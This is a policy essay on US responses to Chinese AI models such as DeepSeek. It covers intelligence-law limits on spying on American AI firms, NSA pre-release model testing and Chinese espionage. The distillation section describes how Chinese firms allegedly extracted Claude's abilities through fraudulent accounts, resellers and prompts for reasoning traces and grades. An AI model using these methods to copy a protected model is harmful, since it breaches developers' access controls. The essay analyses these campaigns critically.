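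The quickest practical measures restricted Americans' use of DeepSeek. On 24 January, the Friday before the market fell, the Navy told its members not to use it. The Pentagon began blocking the website on the evening of 28 January, though some staff could still reach it the next day. Thousands of defence personnel were meanwhile using DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to the platform's chief executive.

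The National Security Council began reviewing DeepSeek's implications for national security. Senators from both parties then asked the Pentagon how employees' use of the chatbot might have affected the Pentagon's networks, in a letter published in February (Sen. Budd's office, 2025). A former official told FedScoop that a separate White House check on which agencies were using DeepSeek was very informal and led to nothing significant. Many agencies restricted DeepSeek on their own.

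The Japan Times (2025) reported that top White House advisers were also alarmed that DeepSeek might have used distillation to benefit from American models. This gave them a way to explain R1 without concluding that China had become much better at AI research, but distillation was at most a small part of the explanation.

In Congress, R1 mostly strengthened existing positions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for stronger export controls, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end cooperation with China on AI, as Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reported. Others took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that it was too early to judge. He said the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might take another year or two to have their full effect. The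 administration was already considering a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but sales remained legal until April.

None of these measures dealt with why officials had been surprised. The government did not address that publicly until the Action Plan in July.

### DeepSeek V4 as a test of expectations

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the US government was much better prepared to assess it. CAISI published its results within a week, far faster than it had for R1. DeepSeek also claimed less, acknowledging that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models, while Epoch AI estimated a gap closer to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Officials and investors therefore had a modest estimate from DeepSeek at the start and an independent one soon afterwards.

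But V4 was an easy test. R1 came about four months after o1-preview, while CAISI put V4 eight months behind, so anyone extrapolating from R1 would have expected a better model. A calm response to V4 would be weak evidence of how people would respond to a model ahead of the trend. Steady share prices would be weak evidence too, because by 2026 Nvidia's investors already knew that DeepSeek made cheap models.

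Expectations may not have fully adjusted. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), drawing on conversations with officials, reported that Chinese and Japanese models had got closer to the American frontier "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". The article does not identify the agencies or say what they had anticipated. CAISI's tests from May and July suggest that Chinese models were gaining only slowly, if at all. Axios cited a public ranking that placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. If rankings like that had impressed the officials, they were reacting to the same combination of a flattering comparison and a very low price that had caused the alarm over R1.

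## US legal limits on collecting against American companies

To measure China's lag accurately, US analysts need to know about American models that only their developers have seen. The officials who heard OpenAI's estimate of its lead before R1 could have asked for the supporting evidence, but the CIA could not lawfully have bribed an engineer or broken into a server to check the estimate.

US law limits the purposes for which intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans and their companies, and the methods they may use, but it does not ban such collection outright. An agency can still learn a good deal about an American developer, mostly by reading what the developer publishes or by asking it for information.

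### Why the rules exist

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal-security role, partly because it feared creating a secret police. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church nevertheless found that the CIA had compiled files on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups. Over about 30 years, American telegraph companies had also given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams without a warrant.

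Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Its original rules generally require the government to show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The main rules for intelligence work that FISA does not cover are in *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Reagan signed and President George W. Bush amended. A president can change the order without Congress, and a company cannot sue under it.

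### What counts as foreign, and who counts as American

The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or people, or of international terrorists. DeepSeek's plans qualify because it is a foreign organisation, even if it has no link to the Chinese state, but OpenAI's plans do not. FISA's definition is narrower. It covers only information related to protecting against threats such as sabotage or spying, or to US defence, security or foreign affairs. If the information concerns an American, it must be necessary for one of those purposes, not just related to it.

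Both sets of rules protect "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, groups made up largely of them, and companies incorporated in the United States. A company's status therefore depends on where it is incorporated, not on the nationality of its owners or staff.

Both the order and FISA make an exception for companies under foreign government control, but the order's exception is broader. Under the order, a company loses its status as a United States person if a foreign government directs and controls it. Under FISA, it generally loses that status only if the government openly acknowledges the control. A company that Beijing secretly controlled could therefore be a United States person under FISA but not under the order.

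### What the order allows

Section 2.3 of the order lets agencies collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Each agency has its own procedures, but all must permit ten kinds of information, including public information, information that a person agrees to provide, foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. An analyst may therefore read Google's papers and write down what a Google researcher volunteers about a visit to a Beijing laboratory.

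The FBI normally collects foreign intelligence that can be obtained only inside the United States. Other agencies may do so when the intelligence is significant, but not "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". If the CIA asks an American chip dealer about a Chinese customer, its purpose is foreign, even though it will also learn something about the dealer. Its purpose would be domestic if it asked the dealer what OpenAI was buying and no foreign party was involved. A 1982 Pentagon regulation defined domestic activities as those inside the United States without a significant connection to a foreign power, organisation or person.

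The list also includes satellite pictures, provided that the agency did not direct the satellite at specific US persons. An agency could not use this provision to photograph the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site to estimate Google's computing power. Epoch AI is free to count the towers, however, and the agency could read its published estimate.

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use the least intrusive technique feasible inside the United States or against US persons abroad. It also bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. With narrow exceptions, only the FBI may search property there without consent or physically follow a US person. For any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must also find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its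 agent.

The order bars intelligence officers from joining an American organisation on an agency's behalf without telling the organisation, unless approved procedures allow it and the agency's head or a designee finds it essential. The CIA therefore could not secretly place an officer in an American AI company's research team unless both conditions were met. The order also bars agencies from asking anyone else to do what it forbids, so they could not ask a friendly foreign service to spy on OpenAI for them.

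### Incidental collection

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American phone, email and cloud companies without a separate court order for each target. The court approves the targeting and handling procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies may not target a US person anywhere, or anyone inside the United States. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages, a practice called reverse targeting. For example, the NSA could not target a Chinese scientist in order to read his emails with an American friend at Anthropic about the company's next model.

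The NSA may target the same scientist for what he knows about a Chinese laboratory, if that falls within a topic the court has approved. It will then also receive his friend's side of the correspondence, which is lawful and is called incidental collection. ODNI estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, stresses that the program captures information on an American person or company only when a target talks to or about them. With so many targets, that can still be a lot of information.

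Agencies usually mask American names in their reports, writing "a US AI company" instead of "Anthropic", for example, unless the name is necessary to understand the intelligence. An official with a good reason can ask for the name later. Masking protects private citizens quite well but AI companies less, because there are so few frontier developers that an informed reader could often guess the company's name.

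The most bitter dispute is over the power of the FBI and other agencies to search material already collected under Section 702 for a US person's communications without a warrant. The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, lists improper searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. *Section 702*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues in reply that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as an FBI agent investigating tax fraud can consult tax returns. It adds that the FISA court has accepted this position four times. But a federal judge in New York disagreed in a terrorism-case ruling made public in January 2025. The comparison with tax returns is also weak, because people know they are sending those to the government.

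By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. That is still a large improvement on 2022, but it does not settle whether a judge should approve the remaining searches.

### Counterintelligence and the FBI

Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying and sabotage, gives agencies a lawful reason to collect information involving an American AI company when the company is a victim. If Chinese hackers are copying a developer's weights, the NSA can track the hackers abroad, while the FBI can ask the developer for its server logs and investigate any employee who may be helping the hackers.

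The FBI must meet a higher threshold to use more intrusive methods. The table summarises the main statutes and the attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI.

| Step | Threshold | What the FBI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A legitimate purpose, but no specific suspicion | Read public sources, interview people and use informants |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a crime or security threat may exist | Use most methods that need no court order |
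| National security letter | Relevance to an authorised national security investigation | Demand certain phone, internet and financial records, but not the content of messages |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat | Use any lawful method, with court approval where the law requires it |
| Criminal search warrant | Probable cause that the search will find evidence of a crime | Search a building, device or account |
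| FISA surveillance order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Intercept the target's communications |

Having a Chinese co-author or investor does not make an American an agent of a foreign power. In a spying case, the FBI would generally have to show that the person was knowingly gathering intelligence for a foreign power in a way that broke, or might break, criminal law.

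The FBI can also collect foreign intelligence when it suspects no crime or threat, but the 2008 guidelines then require it to deal with Americans openly and with their consent as far as practicable. So even the FBI, which has the broadest powers of any agency inside the US, has no general authority to secretly find out how good an American model is.

### Four cases

OpenAI is incorporated in the United States, and the abilities of its unreleased model are not foreign intelligence. The CIA and the NSA may not hack the company or recruit an employee to learn about those abilities. They may read OpenAI's publications, accept a briefing or test the model with the company's permission. If China stole the model's weights, the agencies could collect information about the stolen copy and how China was using it, because that would be information about Chinese capabilities.

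**A Chinese company's American subsidiary.** Suppose DeepSeek set up a subsidiary in Delaware to sell its services. The subsidiary would be a United States person even if DeepSeek owned all of it, because DeepSeek is a private company, not a government. The parent in Hangzhou would not be a United States person, so the NSA could target it and incidentally collect its messages to the subsidiary. Work that the subsidiary did for its parent would have a significant foreign connection, so it would probably not be "domestic activity" in the Pentagon's sense. The FBI would need a court order to intercept the subsidiary's own communications. It could seek one if it had evidence that the Chinese government secretly controlled the subsidiary, because FISA allows a company to be both a United States person and a foreign power.

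**An American developer's foreign subsidiary.** Google bought DeepMind, a British company, in 2014. A subsidiary incorporated in Britain is not a United States person, even if an American company owns all of it, so US agencies legally have more freedom to collect on Google's researchers in London than on those in California. That freedom is limited because some of the London staff are American citizens and much of their correspondence is with the parent company. Targeting the subsidiary under Section 702 to learn what Google was doing in California would be reverse targeting. Collecting on the subsidiary would also mean spying on a company in Britain, one of the United States' closest intelligence partners.

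**A Chinese message about an American company.** If the NSA intercepts a message in which a Chinese engineer tells his manager that an American competitor has solved a problem in reinforcement learning, and describes how, the agency may report that the Chinese company knows this and what it plans to do about it. The NSA would mask the American company's name and could include details of the method only as far as readers needed them to understand the Chinese company's position. The FBI could then warn the American company. Analysts would have learned something about the American company by accident, but they could not go back to the engineer's messages to learn more about the American company's work.

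### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The FISA court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that the current orders will expire on 17 March 2027. Until then, the ban on targeting US persons also still applies to that collection.

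American communications companies still have to comply with their orders. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the orders and stop providing material while the courts decided, but McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2008 precedent in which the FISA court enforced an order against a company after the law authorizing it had expired.

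If Congress does nothing, the government will need an individual order for each target once the current authority runs out. This could affect the tracking of foreign AI companies more than the tracking of foreign governments. A Chinese ministry is plainly a foreign power, but an engineer at a private company may be neither a foreign power nor its agent. The NSA could still intercept his communications abroad under Executive Order 12333, but it would lose the compelled help of American companies. That loss would matter more if his company rents American cloud services or uses American chatbots, because American providers might then have a great deal of its data. They would probably have little from an engineer who uses only Chinese apps.

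Congress let all of FISA's Title VII expire, including Section 704, which required a court order to target a US person abroad. Once existing orders end, the main safeguard in such cases will apparently be the attorney general's finding of probable cause under the executive order. Losing the court-order requirement is a drawback even for civil-liberties groups that would rather see Section 702 lapse than continue without a warrant rule.

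Supporters of renewal stress how much the government relies on the program. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, though that figure does not measure how often the same information was available elsewhere. Before the lapse, the chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Cotton and Grassley, asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose, look for other lawful ways to collect on them and, if necessary, draft a new executive order to fill the gap.

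The argument has since shifted to timing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and the new majority is likely to want more privacy protections. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Himes, a Democrat, also wants to act first, because he expects a very different law if Congress waits. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms and thinks the reformers have never been closer to success. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the advocacy group Demand Progress and 26 others urged leaders to keep the subject out of the defence bill. Negotiators had still not settled the question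 on 18 November.

### Measuring against a frontier that agencies may not spy on

The rules leave US analysts with an odd imbalance. They may use secret methods to find out what DeepSeek has built but not released, while for OpenAI they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. This affects estimates of the capability lag, which usually compare release dates. If a delay is the time between a developer having a working model and releasing it, then

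true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released six months earlier. If the American company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for one, the true lag is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months. Agencies can try to discover the Chinese company's delay by spying, but they have to ask the American company about its delay.

American companies have reasons to slant their answers. A company that wants tighter export controls may say China is very close behind, while one that is raising money may stress its lead. Analysts can compare several companies' answers and ask for test results instead of opinions, but they cannot secretly check whether a company left out its best model.

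Asking US companies for information is also slower than it sounds. The hurdles that The Cipher Brief complained about exist partly because the rules begin to apply so early. Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that agencies generally treat information as "collected" when they receive it, which triggers limits on keeping and sharing it. Looking at something without saving or using it does not count. An analyst who takes notes on a call with an American engineer has therefore probably collected information about a US person and has to know which category allows it and how long to keep it, so an analyst who is unsure of the rules may decide not to call.

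Feldman finds a similar problem in the agencies' own use of AI. ODNI's interim guidance of November 2024 does not treat buying a commercial model as collecting its training data. But if an agency trains the model further on material about US persons, it must follow rules on searching and retention that were written for databases. Feldman argues that these rules make little sense for a model, which does not hold individual records that an agency could look up or delete. He also argues that cautious agencies will buy commercial systems they cannot inspect. He proposes exemptions for models with verifiable privacy protections. Agencies can test the American models they buy, but they learn nothing this way about models that are not for sale.

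Civil-liberties groups have good reason to resist looser rules, since the searches that the Brennan Center describes happened long after the reforms of the 1970s. Those abuses involved communications that agencies had collected without people's knowledge, so they are a stronger argument for limiting secret collection than for making open meetings hard to arrange. The telegraph companies are a more troubling precedent, because they cooperated willingly and their customers lost their privacy. An AI company also holds its users' private conversations, and its consent to a meeting should not be taken as its users' consent.

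The groups also want to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. In principle, an agency could use purchased data to follow the movements of an AI company's staff. Banning these purchases would not prevent analysts from reading papers or talking to engineers.

The best compromise would be to quickly approve open, voluntary conversations about technology and keep the current limits on secret collection and on customers' data. The order already permits such conversations, so agencies and the attorney general could probably make most of this change by revising their own procedures.

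### The NSA and the June 2026 order

President Trump created a more formal route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme through which American developers could give the government access to their most capable models before release.

The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems passes a threshold. Officials set the threshold through classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other agencies. Developers may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. They may also choose those partners together with the government. The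 order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence to release a model.

All this fits Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. The access could also help the NSA track China's progress. If it ran the same classified tests on an unreleased American model and a downloadable Chinese one, it could compare the Chinese model directly with the real frontier, at least in hacking. But the June order does not assign that comparison to anyone, and the access is subject to limits on use and disclosure. A developer could reasonably insist that the NSA use its model only to assess and reduce risks.

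Officials fought over who should do the testing. In May, the national cyber director proposed an evaluation centre inside ODNI, although the Commerce Department's CAISI already had the staff and equipment. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reports that CAISI took down a web page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because of what The Washington Post called White House "sensitivity". Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should contribute their cybersecurity knowledge but not control the whole process, since the NSA has no special expertise in areas such as biological weapons. That division is sensible, and the June order partly follows it by limiting the NSA's role to testing hacking ability.

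Another dispute was over how long the government could have a model. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed that nearly identical version in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to an event. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

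The objections since then have mostly been about secrecy. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that developers will have little chance to challenge the NSA's decision, because the tests are classified and officials only have to share the results "as appropriate". The White House finished the framework in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether participants could share them with foreign governments.

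Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order's text does not go that far, but companies are under pressure to take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly urged Meta to join after OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models. The government is also a large customer of these companies and controls what they may export. WSGR notes that the Biden administration had used a defence production law to demand information from developers, so a company that refuses cannot be sure the request will stay voluntary.

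In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may keep what it learns or use it for anything besides security testing. Publishing the rules on use and retention would answer much of the civil-liberties objection without revealing the tests.

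### Foreign trade secrets

A separate rule bars agencies from collecting signals intelligence to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Obama's 2014 directive on signals intelligence and President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 allow agencies to collect foreign companies' private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. The United States has long used this distinction to criticise China, which it accuses of stealing foreign technology for Chinese companies.

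The rule allows the NSA to try to learn DeepSeek's unpublished training method in order to tell the president how soon China could have a dangerous model, but not to help OpenAI build a better product. Obama's directive also states that uncovering trade or sanctions violations does not count as seeking a competitive advantage, so agencies may look for smuggled chips even if American companies might benefit.

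Warnings to companies are harder to categorize. Telling Anthropic that a Chinese company is using thousands of false accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model is a security warning, but telling it which abilities the Chinese company values most begins to look like market research. This distinction matters more now that NSPM-11 has made American competitiveness a reason to collect on foreign AI. Officials can use such intelligence to set export rules or research budgets without giving any company a rival's secrets, but they will be more tempted to share those secrets if Chinese developers move ahead in a method that American companies want.

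## How China and US allies watch foreign developers, and their limits at home

The public evidence that China steals American AI technology is uneven. A court has upheld one Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets, but not the charge that he did it for the Chinese state. The largest accusations are that Chinese companies copied American models by querying them. These accusations depend heavily on the American companies' own records.

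### Reading, recruitment and theft by insiders

The easiest way for China to follow American AI is to read what American companies publish. This is legal, and Chinese officials evidently do some of it. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce cited American companies' research reports as evidence that those companies train on the outputs of Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). But the leading American companies publish much less about their methods than DeepSeek does, so China can learn less this way than the United States can learn from DeepSeek's publications.

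The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

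In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department still sanctioned five Chinese entities in October (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they add little to the case that Beijing was behind the theft.

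The case also shows why recruitment is hard to classify. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of many schemes that encourage people to bring their skills to China. He promised to help the country reach an international level in computing infrastructure. An engineer can see from such schemes that the state rewards certain knowledge, and can decide to steal it without any official asking him to.

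### The case for cyber intrusion

*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In written testimony to the committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, named hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation as the main threats to AI developers. He illustrated the insider threat with Ding, whom he described as convicted of espionage, which is no longer true. He cited a White House statement for distillation but gave no example of a foreign service hacking into an AI company.

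Hacking therefore remains a credible threat, though no public case matches Ding's. Feith recalls that 14 years earlier an NSA director called China's online theft of American intellectual property the greatest transfer of wealth in history. AI developers are an obvious next target. A break-in might also stay out of public view because the company doesn't notice it or tells only the FBI. Beijing routinely denies such operations.

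Feith also describes a problem much like the American failure to notice DeepSeek. A start-up can become strategically important within months, but the US government may recognise this only after the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. He argues that China is looking for such companies through investors, suppliers, research partners and hackers. If so, Chinese collectors may sometimes recognise an American start-up's importance before the US government does.

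### The September 2026 advisory

Chinese companies can also learn from American models by using them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called this practice, known as distillation, the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

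Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies object to how the Chinese companies allegedly got their data. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, for example, so a Chinese developer has to go through an intermediary. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", along with premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share.

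Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence. The company reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; safe replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
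| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples for training a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a stronger model can help train a weaker one even if the weaker model never copies its text.

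Anthropic attributed the accounts by comparing network addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical data attached to requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are good reasons to believe the attribution, but outsiders cannot check them against the logs. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and argues that its findings support the chip export controls it has long favoured.

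### How much the agencies added

The advisory overlaps with Anthropic's account in several places. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies repeat the detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch and refer to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies probably relied on company logs for much of the advisory.

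The agencies also describe details that would be harder to find in an American company's logs, such as systems that strip identifying data from requests, choose routes by price and check whether the American company has started to send worse answers. The NSA may have learned some of this by spying on the Chinese companies, though resellers or informants could also have supplied it. In the sections on individual companies, the agencies list models and skills without showing the records behind them.

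The agencies compiled some of the lists carelessly. They name twelve American models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Two of them came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but then most of the list is irrelevant to the model that surprised Washington. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose outputs anyone can train on without a secret account because OpenAI released the model's weights under a permissive licence.

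The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of data obtained by distillation. What DeepSeek paid for such data was probably small. Suppose it bought 10 billion tokens at $15 per million. The bill would be

10,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $150,000,

or less than 3% of the published figure. The complaint makes more sense if the agencies mean what American companies had spent to build the models that produced the answers, though no developer includes its competitors' research costs in its own budget.

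The agencies' claim about the Chinese state is their weakest. They wrote that the companies "likely" acted with the government's awareness, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises their position as tacit encouragement. This is plausible, given how closely Beijing follows the industry, but Beijing could have known what the companies were doing without having planned it.

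### Replies from Beijing and the companies

Beijing had already answered a similar charge in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that Chinese models had come out too soon after their American rivals to have been copied from them. This is a reasonable argument against the copying of a whole model, since training one takes time. It is a weaker argument that no copying took place, because a developer can add a few weeks of another model's answers near the end of training.

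The day after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The defense of distillation fits poorly with the denial, because it would matter most if the allegations were true. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because anyone may download a Chinese open-weight model, while the agencies allege fraudulent access to closed ones.

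In a briefer response, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and accused Washington of making false allegations (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). By 10 September, none of the six companies was publicly known to have rebutted the specific allegations (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may stay quiet on legal advice.

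The dispute may never reach a court. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) cites a Chinese intellectual property specialist who thinks American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. It also reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging officials not to confuse normal development with unauthorised access to data. The evidence for distillation is strong enough to take seriously, but unlike the evidence against Ding, it has not been tested in court.

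### Why distillation complicates estimates of Chinese progress

A test of a Chinese model measures what the model can do, whoever's work made it possible. To find out how far behind its developer would be without American help, an analyst would need

independent lag = measured lag + time saved by distillation.

Suppose a Chinese model's test score puts it six months behind American models. The score doesn't show how much time distillation saved the developer. If distillation saved one month, the developer would be seven months behind without it, and cutting off access to American models would make little difference. If it saved six months, the developer would be a year behind without it, and better account security might slow China as much as an export rule.

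Specialists disagree about the size of that saving, but the motive is clear, because Chinese companies have so little computing power. Epoch AI noted in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic had spent over ten times more on computing in a year than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded from the companies' disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

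Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from a frontier model give a new reasoning model a good start, but doubts that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude was probably the work of a small team and is likely to have a negligible effect on its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax, the other two companies in Anthropic's report, used Claude much more broadly.

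Anthropic's figures support that distinction. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, although the advisory gives it more space than any other company. Still, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are not trivial compared with the roughly 800,000 samples it used to fine-tune R1, and Anthropic could count only exchanges from accounts it detected on its own service.

The best evidence that R1 was independent work is still R1-Zero, which improved greatly at mathematics by being rewarded for answers that a program could check. But R1-Zero was built on V3, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could therefore have learned from those answers without anyone intending it.

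An analyst also has to know how much a developer distills in order to judge what kind of surprise to expect. A company that depends on the outputs of American models can't copy a model it can't query, so it would fall further behind if American companies kept their best models internal for longer. A company with strong methods of its own would be less affected and could more easily produce something no American company had.

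The agencies recommend that American companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. This could eventually provide a rough test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If Chinese models then improved more slowly, particularly in the skills the companies had targeted, distillation had probably mattered a great deal. The test would be far from conclusive, because chip supplies and research methods would change at the same time. Companies would also sometimes give honest customers worse answers by mistake.

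### What China's spy chief sees in American models

Chinese agencies cannot test American models as easily as CAISI tests Chinese ones. A Chinese tester cannot download Claude and has to use Anthropic's servers, probably through a reseller. Anthropic might see the questions, block the account or, on US agencies' advice, give weaker answers, which could lead the Chinese to underestimate the model.

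China's leaders keep most of the conclusions from their own intelligence collection secret, but one senior official has described his concerns in public. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. In September 2026 he published an article on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He warned that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of software flaws and link them into complete attacks, and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

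Chen was more specific than his American counterparts, who named no Chinese model when they presented their 2026 threat assessment to the Senate. But he could have learned about both models from published material, and nothing else in Martin's account of the article required a spy. Chen also didn't estimate how far China was from the American frontier. The article is therefore better evidence of what worries Beijing than of how much it knows.

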